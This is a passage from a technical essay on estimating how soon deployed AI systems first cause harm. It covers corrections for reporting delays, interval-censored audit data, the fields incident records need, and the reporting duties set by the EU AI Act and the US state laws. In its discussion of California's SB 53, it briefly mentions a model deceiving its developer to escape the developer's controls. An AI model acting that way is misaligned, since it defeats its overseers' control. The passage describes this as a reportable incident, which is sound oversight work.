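The calculation above assumes that no delay exceeds three quarters. If a fifth of all harms took longer than that to be reported, the reports would look the same, but every value of G would be 20% lower and every corrected count 25% higher. Hiabu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming a known maximum delay that is shorter than the period of observation. In a 1989 analysis of AIDS cases traced to blood transfusions, Kalbfleisch and Lawless found that such data do not determine the total number of infections.

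The correction for delay accounts for harms that are reported late but not for those that are never reported, because G(a) is the share on record at age a among only the harms that somebody will eventually report. If p is the probability that a harm is ever reported, the share of all harms on record at age a is p·G(a). With p = 0.25 and G(a) = 0.6, only 15% of harms of that age are on record, and correcting for delay alone would raise the figure to 25%.

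### Delays in AI incident data

Abraham and colleagues fitted a delay distribution to the AI Incident Database's records of driverless cars. A log-normal curve, in which the logarithm of the delay is normally distributed, fitted better than an exponential or Weibull curve. Its parameters are 2.84 and 2.59. They do not state the unit, but only days is compatible with their average delay of 170 days. Then

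G(d) = Φ((ln d − 2.84) / 2.59)

| Time since the harm | Share on record | Correction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 37% | 2.7 |
| 30 days | 59% | 1.7 |
| 90 days | 74% | 1.4 |
| 180 days | 82% | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 88% | 1.1 |

Half of the reports arrive within 17 days, but the slowest take years, so the average is a poor summary. The fitted curve has an average of about 490 days, or 110 if we leave out delays of more than five years, as Abraham and colleagues did with their data. Neither is close to the observed average of 170 days.

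Abraham and colleagues corrected the last six months of data because 95% of the observed delays were shorter than that, but the curve also disagrees with this figure, putting only 82% below six months. A count from six months ago would therefore need to be raised by about 5% using the first percentage and 22% using the second. It is also unclear whether the delays cover only the first report of each incident. The 75 incidents drew 565 reports, and if the calculation included follow-up articles, the first reports came sooner than the table implies. Abraham and colleagues also list no adjustment for right truncation among their data preparation steps, and if they made none, the estimated delays would tend to be too short.

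Deepfake incidents enter the same database much faster. For incidents after 2021, the median delay was one day, the average was 17 days, and 97.7% were recorded within four months. Before 2019, delays of several years were common. Some of this improvement may be an artefact of the data ending in 2025, which leaves room for a five-year delay after an incident in 2018 but not after one in 2023. This truncation could explain why the very long delays seem to have disappeared, but it probably can't explain a median of one day alone.

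An analyst should therefore not use the delay curve for one kind of harm to correct counts of another. At 30 days, the driverless-car curve would multiply a count by 1.7, which would be far too much for deepfakes if half of them are on record after a day and nearly all within four months. Abraham and colleagues assume that the delay does not depend on severity, but it may, since a fatal crash probably reaches the press sooner than a scraped bumper.

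### Correcting the survival curve

To estimate a survival curve, the analyst can weight each reported harm by 1/G(a), as with randomly assigned observation periods. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) bases insurance forecasts on such weights and uses the delay distribution to estimate the probability that a claim is already on record.

Suppose that all 100 deployments in the running example started on the same day, that the analysis takes place at the end of month 12, and that the four harms are those on record by then. With the driverless-car delays, the calculation becomes:

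| Month of harm | Time left for a report | Share on record | Added hazard, uncorrected | Added hazard, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 months | 0.87 | 0.0100 | 0.0115 |
| 4 | 8 months | 0.85 | 0.0111 | 0.0131 |
| 7 | 5 months | 0.80 | 0.0143 | 0.0178 |
| 10 | 2 months | 0.69 | 0.0250 | 0.0363 |

The estimate of H(10) rises from 0.060 to 0.079, and the estimated probability of a first harm within ten months rises from 5.9% to 7.6%. The standard error grows from 0.032 to 0.044, because the harm at month 10 was already the most influential and now receives the largest weight. The upper limit of the fixed-width band rises from 12.5% to 16.3%. This calculation still treats the delay curve as known. If we also assume a reporting probability of 0.25, the estimated probability of a first harm within ten months becomes 27%.

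Weighting the harms does not help with a recent month that has no reports, since zero divided by any share is still zero. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (Shikuri and Fujisawa, 2025) adjusts the exposure instead. For a deployment with no report, it weights each moment by the probability that a harm at that moment would be on record by now. With the driverless-car delays, the last 30 days without a report count as about 13 days of harm-free use.

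Shikuri and Fujisawa also show why early estimates are difficult. If a new system has run for only three months, the analyst sees only harms that both occurred and were recorded in that time. When harm is rare, a system with twice the rate of harm and half the share reported within three months would produce nearly the same records. They therefore estimate the reporting delay from an older group with complete follow-up and apply it to the new one. A vendor could do the same with an earlier model version, if customers report harms from both versions equally fast.

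The benefit of modelling delays depends on how long they are compared with the follow-up. In one simulation, the average delay was as long as the longest follow-up. A method that borrowed from the older group but ignored delays had an error of 0.180 in its predicted survival curves at that follow-up, and modelling the delays as well reduced the error to 0.132. When the average delay was a fifth as long, the error fell only from 0.127 to 0.125.

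A simpler option is back-censoring, in which the analyst ends the curve some time before the day of analysis. The analyst ignores everything that happened after that earlier date but uses later reports of harms that happened before it. This discards recent data and leaves some bias. With the driverless-car reporting delays, ending the curve five months early would still miss a fifth of the harms closest to the cut-off.

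### How long failures stay unnoticed

Nobody can report a harm before someone notices it. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 AI failures documented in public sources and classed 19 (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people found the failure through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. The median time to detection was 3 days for all 36 failures and 30 days for the five in which the evaluation system itself was at fault.

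At least one of the 19 silent failures must have been found in under a week, because otherwise the median for the whole sample would be at least a week, not three days. Bajaj's description of silent failures as taking weeks to months to find therefore does not fit all of them. "Silent" here describes how people found a failure better than how long it took. A few cases did last for years. The accounting errors of the British Post Office's Horizon system, in use from 1999, led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people before the fault became known, although Horizon is an AI system only under a broad definition.

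The sample cannot show how common long delays are. Bajaj drew it from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press, so it consists mostly of severe cases. Bajaj also assigned the labels. A second engineer checked 20 cases and agreed on the type of failure in all of them, but did not check detection times. The sample is also right-truncated, because it cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet. The true median for failures of this kind is therefore probably longer than 72 hours.

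### Harms found by inspection

When an audit uncovers a harm, the analyst often knows only that it happened after the last clean check, at time L, and no later than the check that found it, at time R. The first-harm time is then interval-censored:

L < T ≤ R

Databases also contain uncertain dates. Sangari and Dallal found large spikes of cyber incidents on 1 January, apparently because whoever entered them knew only the year. They spread those incidents over the year in proportion to the others and left them out when estimating delays. The date a system went live can be uncertain as well. If we know only that it went live in March and first caused harm in September, its first-harm time could be anything from about five to seven months.

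Using the date of discovery as the date of harm makes systems look safer than they are. With a constant hazard of 0.02 a month and one audit a year, the curve would show no harm for the first eleven months, even though 20% of deployments would have caused harm by then. Using the midpoint between the checks just before and just after the harm would instead make the curve jump at month 6.

In 1976 Bruce Turnbull published an estimator that uses only what the records establish. Suppose 200 operators should check their systems at months 3 and 6, but some miss the first check. The checks find two harms from the first three months, one from the next three, and three that could have happened at any time in the six months. The other 194 systems are clean at month 6. The calculation goes as follows:

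1. Divide time into the shortest intervals that the records can distinguish, here months 0–3, months 3–6 and after month 6, and give each the same starting probability.
2. Share out each uncertain harm among the intervals where it could have happened, in proportion to their current probabilities. The three uncertain harms are at first split 1.5 to 1.5.
3. Recompute each interval's probability from the totals, which are now 3.5 and 2.5 harms out of 200.
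4. Repeat until the numbers stop changing. The next split is 1.75 to 1.25, and it settles at 2 to 1.

The final totals are four harms in the first interval and two in the second, so the estimates are F(3) = 2% and F(6) = 3%. The estimator does not show how the curve rises within an interval. It also assumes that the timing of checks is unrelated to harm, given the harms and clean results already on record. An operator who orders an audit because customers are complaining violates this assumption.

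### One check per deployment

In the extreme case, a regulator might inspect each deployment once, at a time that differs between deployments, and learn only whether it has caused harm yet. The resulting observations are called current status data. *Confidence intervals for the current status model* (2016) notes that such data are common when testing destroys the unit.

Turnbull's method then gives a rising step function, which can jump only at inspection times, as *Model Based Bootstrap Methods for Interval Censored Data* (2013) describes. The estimate converges much more slowly than a Kaplan–Meier curve. With exact dates, every deployment observed through month 6 contributes to the estimate of F(6). With one check each, a visit in month 2 or month 11 says little about F(6), so the estimate depends on visits close to month 6. If n visits are spread over the year and the estimate uses those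 within a window of width w, about nw of them count, and the random error is roughly 1/√(nw). A wider window reduces this error but adds a bias proportional to w, because F changes within the window. The two errors balance when

w ≈ 1/√(nw), so w ≈ n^(−1/3)

The total error therefore shrinks like one over the cube root of n, instead of one over the square root as it does when the dates are exact. Halving the error takes eight times as many deployments instead of four times as many.

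The standard bands fail because they assume the error accumulates over time like Brownian motion. Here the errors at months 3 and 9 come from different visits and are nearly unrelated. Even at a single date, the error follows Chernoff's distribution instead of a normal one. The error's scale depends on the slope of the failure curve, which is hard to estimate, as *The nonparametric bootstrap for the current status model* (2017) points out.

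Bootstrapping, or redrawing deployments with replacement, does not help either. Michael Kosorok proved in 2008 that it gives invalid intervals for the usual estimate. *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics* (2017) explains the failure for a closely related estimator. The true distribution function is smooth near any given date, but the bootstrap samples come from a step function, and at the estimator's slow rate of convergence the difference does not disappear as the sample grows.

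One remedy is to smooth the estimated curve, keep the inspection times fixed and simulate each yes-or-no result from the smoothed curve. This gives valid intervals at chosen dates if the true curve is smooth enough. But under that assumption, a smoothed estimate converges faster than the cube-root rate, so there is less reason to keep the unsmoothed one. Neither approach gives a band for the whole curve without further work.

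An auditor who sets the inspection dates can avoid the problem by checking every deployment at the same few times after its start. The fraction that have caused harm by each check can then be estimated from a simple count, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of n. In the earlier example, all 200 operators completed the check at month 6, so the exact 95% interval for F(6) runs from 1.1% to 6.4%, even though three of the six harms have no more precise date. Such limits for several times combine into a stepped band, like the earlier one for months 2 and 10.

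## What incident records would have to contain

An auditor can inspect a few hundred deployments on fixed dates, but a curve for a whole market has to come from records that vendors and operators routinely keep. Most existing records are created after an incident and describe one harm. A first-harm curve also requires records of every deployment that has caused no harm, so each basic record should describe a deployment and have space to add a harm if one occurs.

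### One record per deployment

The table shows an invented record for one deployment, with the reason for each field.

| Field | Example entry | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment identifier | D-0417 | Five reports could come from five deployments or from one |
| Start date | 3 March 2026 | The harm could belong to month 1 or month 30 |
| Exposure | 1,200 sessions in March, 1,900 in April, and so on | Growing use looks like growing risk |
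| System version | 2.1, then 2.2 from 10 June | An old version's harm-free months count for the new one |
| Last confirmation of no harm | 31 August 2026 | Silence counts as safety |
| Harm date | Between 1 and 6 September 2026 | The date of discovery takes its place, and harm seems to come later |
| Report date | 20 October 2026 | Nobody can correct recent months for late reports |
| End date and reason | 30 November 2026, customer withdrew after the harm | Retirement looks the same as lost contact |

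Incident records are more useful when they give the date of each failure than when they give only totals. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* that an analyst with failure times can work out which units failed. A list of which units failed is not enough to work out the times.

Records would have to give the reason a deployment ended as one of a few fixed categories. "Cancelled" could mean that a customer left over the price or that an operator switched the system off after a near miss. As explained earlier, only the second is likely to bias a Kaplan–Meier estimate badly.

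Confirmation that no harm has occurred is the hardest field to fill, because someone has to check. An automatic monitor could check daily, but monitors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. Those incidents were not necessarily harms, but if monitors missed the same share of harms, and the running example relied on monitors alone, its estimate of 5.9% by month 10 would have to rise to at least 9.3%.

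### What the reporting laws collect

None of the main reporting rules asks for all of these fields.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Exposure recorded | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Without undue delay | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | None (continuous monitoring) | None | Left to the provider | No |
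| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No | Annual summary only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | No | No |
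| US federal crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | Crash | 5 days, or monthly for lesser crashes | No | Yes |
| California, collisions | Companies testing driverless cars | Collision | 10 days | No | Yes |
| California, disengagements (rules behind the 2017–2019 data) | Companies testing driverless cars | Exit from autonomous mode | Once a year | Miles | Yes |

Article 55 is already in force. Its chapter, which covers general-purpose models, has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

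The start date of Article 73 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page gives 2 August 2026. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The sources differ because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to those two later dates but did not change the date for Article 73. On a literal reading, providers have had to report since August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk were also postponed, so the duty covers almost no systems until December 2027. In practice, the later dates are probably the relevant ones.

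The same regulation exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An organisation might therefore run a system from 2026 and fall under the reporting duty only after a redesign in 2029. Its first report would not show whether the system had already caused harm before the redesign, so the analyst could not tell whether the reported harm was the first. If the analyst treats the redesigned system as the same deployment, it should join the risk set at age three years, and only if somebody can confirm that it caused no harm in those years.

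Article 73 allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. These deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they don't limit the delay before then. If nobody notices a harm for a year, a report 380 days after it happened can still be on time.

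The European Commission has issued two templates for these reports. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on the Article 73 template, and a template for systemic-risk models followed that November. The Commission had still not published the final Article 73 guidance when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* described the 2026 changes.

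According to Sidhu and colleagues, the fields that the Commission asks for include a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but all three describe the incident rather than the deployment. The Commission does not define them, so "end date" could mean the day somebody fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. It is also unclear whether a month and year are precise enough. Sidhu and colleagues mention that reporters could mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would let an analyst treat an uncertain date as an interval.

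The template also has fields for the product's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. The version is useful, but when many organisations use the same software, the other numbers may identify only the product. In that case, the analyst could not tell whether two reports came from the same deployment.

Even complete reports would be scattered across different authorities. They normally go to a national authority, but under the 2026 regulation some go to the EU's AI Office. This applies, with exceptions, when one company provides both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on, or when the system is part of a very large online platform. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them.

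Exposure data could come from the monitoring that Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to do after sale. The Act prescribes no method of analysis, but the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027. If the template required the number of active deployments and sessions each month, providers would at least have denominators for calculating incident rates. The public would probably not see these figures, because the plan is part of the provider's technical documentation.

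The two American state laws cover much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, after either unauthorised access to a model's weights or a loss of control. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The fourth does not require harm, so an analyst would have to remove those reports before counting first harms.

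The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition in place of its original threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A Californian report contains the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Neither law makes individual reports public, although California's emergency office must produce an anonymised summary every year from 2027. A hospital or insurer could not use reports under either law to estimate the risk of ordinary harm, because a loss that injures nobody rarely qualifies.

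The rules for automated vehicles cover much more ordinary events. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. A 2025 amendment extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. The regulator publishes the reports but does not collect the miles driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. The Waymo crash rates quoted earlier could be calculated because the company publishes its mileage.

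### A record with a denominator

California's disengagement records are the exception, because they include the miles driven. Pan and colleagues used 479 disengagements by four companies over two years to find out whether the rate per mile was falling. For each company they modelled the expected number of disengagements in month t as

expected count = miles driven in month t × exp(α + βt)

where α sets the company's starting rate and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means improvement.

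The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently at the modelled rate. Its variance equals its mean, and this gives a simple check. Pan and colleagues computed the dispersion

φ = ∑ (observed − expected)² / expected, divided by the degrees of freedom

where the degrees of freedom are the number of months minus the two fitted parameters. If the Poisson model is right, φ should be close to 1. If φ is larger, the standard error of β must grow by a factor of √φ.

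| Company | Disengagements | Dispersion φ | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval, allowing for φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 1.12 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo averaged about nine disengagements a month. Under the Poisson model, monthly counts would typically differ from their expected value by about three, but they actually differed by more than four. Chance is unlikely to explain this. If Waymo has a count for all 24 months, fewer than one in 100 Poisson series would have a dispersion of 2.03 or more.

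Waymo's improvement cannot be distinguished from no change once the interval allows for this variation. Pan and colleagues recommend continuing to monitor Waymo and not reporting progress. For Cruise and Pony AI, the improvement remains clear after the same correction. At 7% a month, Cruise's disengagement rate would have fallen by about four-fifths over the two years. However, disengagements are an imperfect measure of danger because a car can behave hazardously without anyone taking over.

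The standard bands for first harms rely on much the same assumption as the Poisson model. If first harms clustered as much as Waymo's disengagements, with a dispersion of about 2, the upper limit of the fixed-width band at month 10 would rise from 12.5% to 15.1%. An analyst with data on four harms cannot check for such clustering, because monthly counts of zero and one contain almost no information about dispersion. A register covering many more deployments would make the check possible.

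### First events and repeated events

The analysis above counts every disengagement, and a car can disengage many times. For a first-harm curve, a deployment leaves the risk set after its first harm. Zheng and colleagues distinguish recurrent-event data, such as the disengagements, from time-to-event data, such as first harms, and the two types need different models.

The recurrent counterpart of the first-harm curve is the mean cumulative function, M(t), the average number of harms per deployment by time t. Its usual estimate looks exactly like the Nelson–Aalen formula:

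estimated M(t) = ∑ dⱼ / nⱼ, over all harm times tⱼ ≤ t

Here dⱼ also counts second and later harms, and nⱼ counts every deployment still under observation, including those that have already caused harm.

Suppose two vendors each have 100 deployments, all observed for a year, that cause 20 harms in total per vendor. The first vendor's harms come from 20 deployments that cause one each, and the second's come from four deployments that cause five each.

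| | Harms spread over 20 deployments | Harms concentrated in 4 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms per deployment | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of deployments with a first harm | 20% | 4% |
| Standard error of the average, Poisson | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Standard error of the average, from differences between deployments | 0.040 | 0.098 |

An insurer who pays for every harm needs the average, which is the same for both vendors, but a customer who wants to know whether anything will go wrong needs the share with a first harm, which differs by a factor of five. An analyst who had only the total of 20 harms and assumed a Poisson process with equal risks would estimate that share at 1 − exp(−0.20), or 18%, which is close for the first vendor but far too high for the second.

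The concentrated case also shows how overdispersion can arise. Twenty harms from four deployments provide much less information about the average than twenty harms from twenty deployments, so the Poisson standard error in the concentrated case is less than half what it should be. Analysts can detect this only if the incident records include a deployment identifier.

Repeated events are better for measuring the effect of repairs. Test companies revise their software continually, and the trend in disengagements per mile shows whether the revisions work. Analyzing only each car's first disengagement would discard many of the 479 events and mostly describe the software each car started with. Pan and colleagues recommend the same before-and-after comparison for software agents.

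### How much to require

Pan and colleagues argue that AI reliability research now needs better measurement more than another classification of failures. They want a repository that links every failure to the exposure, software version, tools and settings at the time. They say a registry that lists only incidents helps engineers find similar cases but cannot be used to calculate failure rates. They would accept protection for sensitive content if investigators could still reconstruct the event.

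Other proposals would broaden reporting rather than add denominators. Sidhu and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to require reports of only serious incidents, as the AI Act does, or of every incident and near miss. Broader reporting could reveal harms that look trivial individually but are severe in total. It would also burden those who file the reports and the authorities who read them. Near misses would be useful for a first-harm curve mainly as reasons for ending a deployment.

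Exposure data would probably not cost much to collect, since vendors that charge by use already count sessions or tool calls. Getting regular confirmation from every customer would cost much more, but a regulator could limit it to a random sample. If a product had 10,000 deployments and the true probability of harm within ten months was 6%, complete records for a random 1,000 of them would estimate that probability to within about 1.5 percentage points.

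Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle. Zheng and colleagues observe that industrial reliability data are often proprietary and sensitive, which limits what academic researchers can study. Monthly exposure figures would also reveal a vendor's sales to its competitors. Logs of users' conversations raise a separate privacy problem, but a vendor can report the number of sessions without disclosing what users wrote.

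A vendor can also publish much less than one record per deployment. For the running example, the Kaplan–Meier and Aalen–Johansen estimates require only the numbers of harms, retirements and deployments at risk at each age. A small table of these counts is enough to compute all the standard bands, and it names no customer. However, an outsider could not use it to adjust for the type of customer or detect clusters among resellers. With only 40 deployments at risk and one harm, a well-informed competitor might also guess which organisation was involved.

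Fear of liability affects harm reports more than exposure data, since a company admits no fault by reporting its number of sessions. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, distinguish two aims of incident reporting, learning from past failures and holding somebody responsible for them. Systems that pursue both are rare, because a company that expects a fine has a reason not to report voluntarily. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for the two aims. American aviation has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of employees.

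Voluntary reporting can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the aviation regulator's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. If a register captured the same share of harms from AI systems, correcting for the missing ones would raise the estimated cumulative hazard by only about 10%. But an operator whose system has leaked medical records would probably be less forthcoming than a pilot, because pilots aren't blamed for hitting wildlife.

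A legal duty to report does not remove this problem, because a deadline that starts when the operator becomes aware of a harm gives a reluctant operator a reason not to look for one. Requiring periodic confirmation would partly counter this, since an operator who had not checked would have to say so or make a false statement.

Incident records also have to link each report to its deployment, even when they protect the reporter. Wei and Heim distinguish confidential reports, where only certain parties know who sent them, from anonymous ones. Anonymity may encourage more candour, but if the report has no deployment identifier, the analyst cannot match it to a start date or tell whether the harm was the deployment's first. With a confidential report, the body that runs the register could make the match and publish only the number of first harms at each deployment age.
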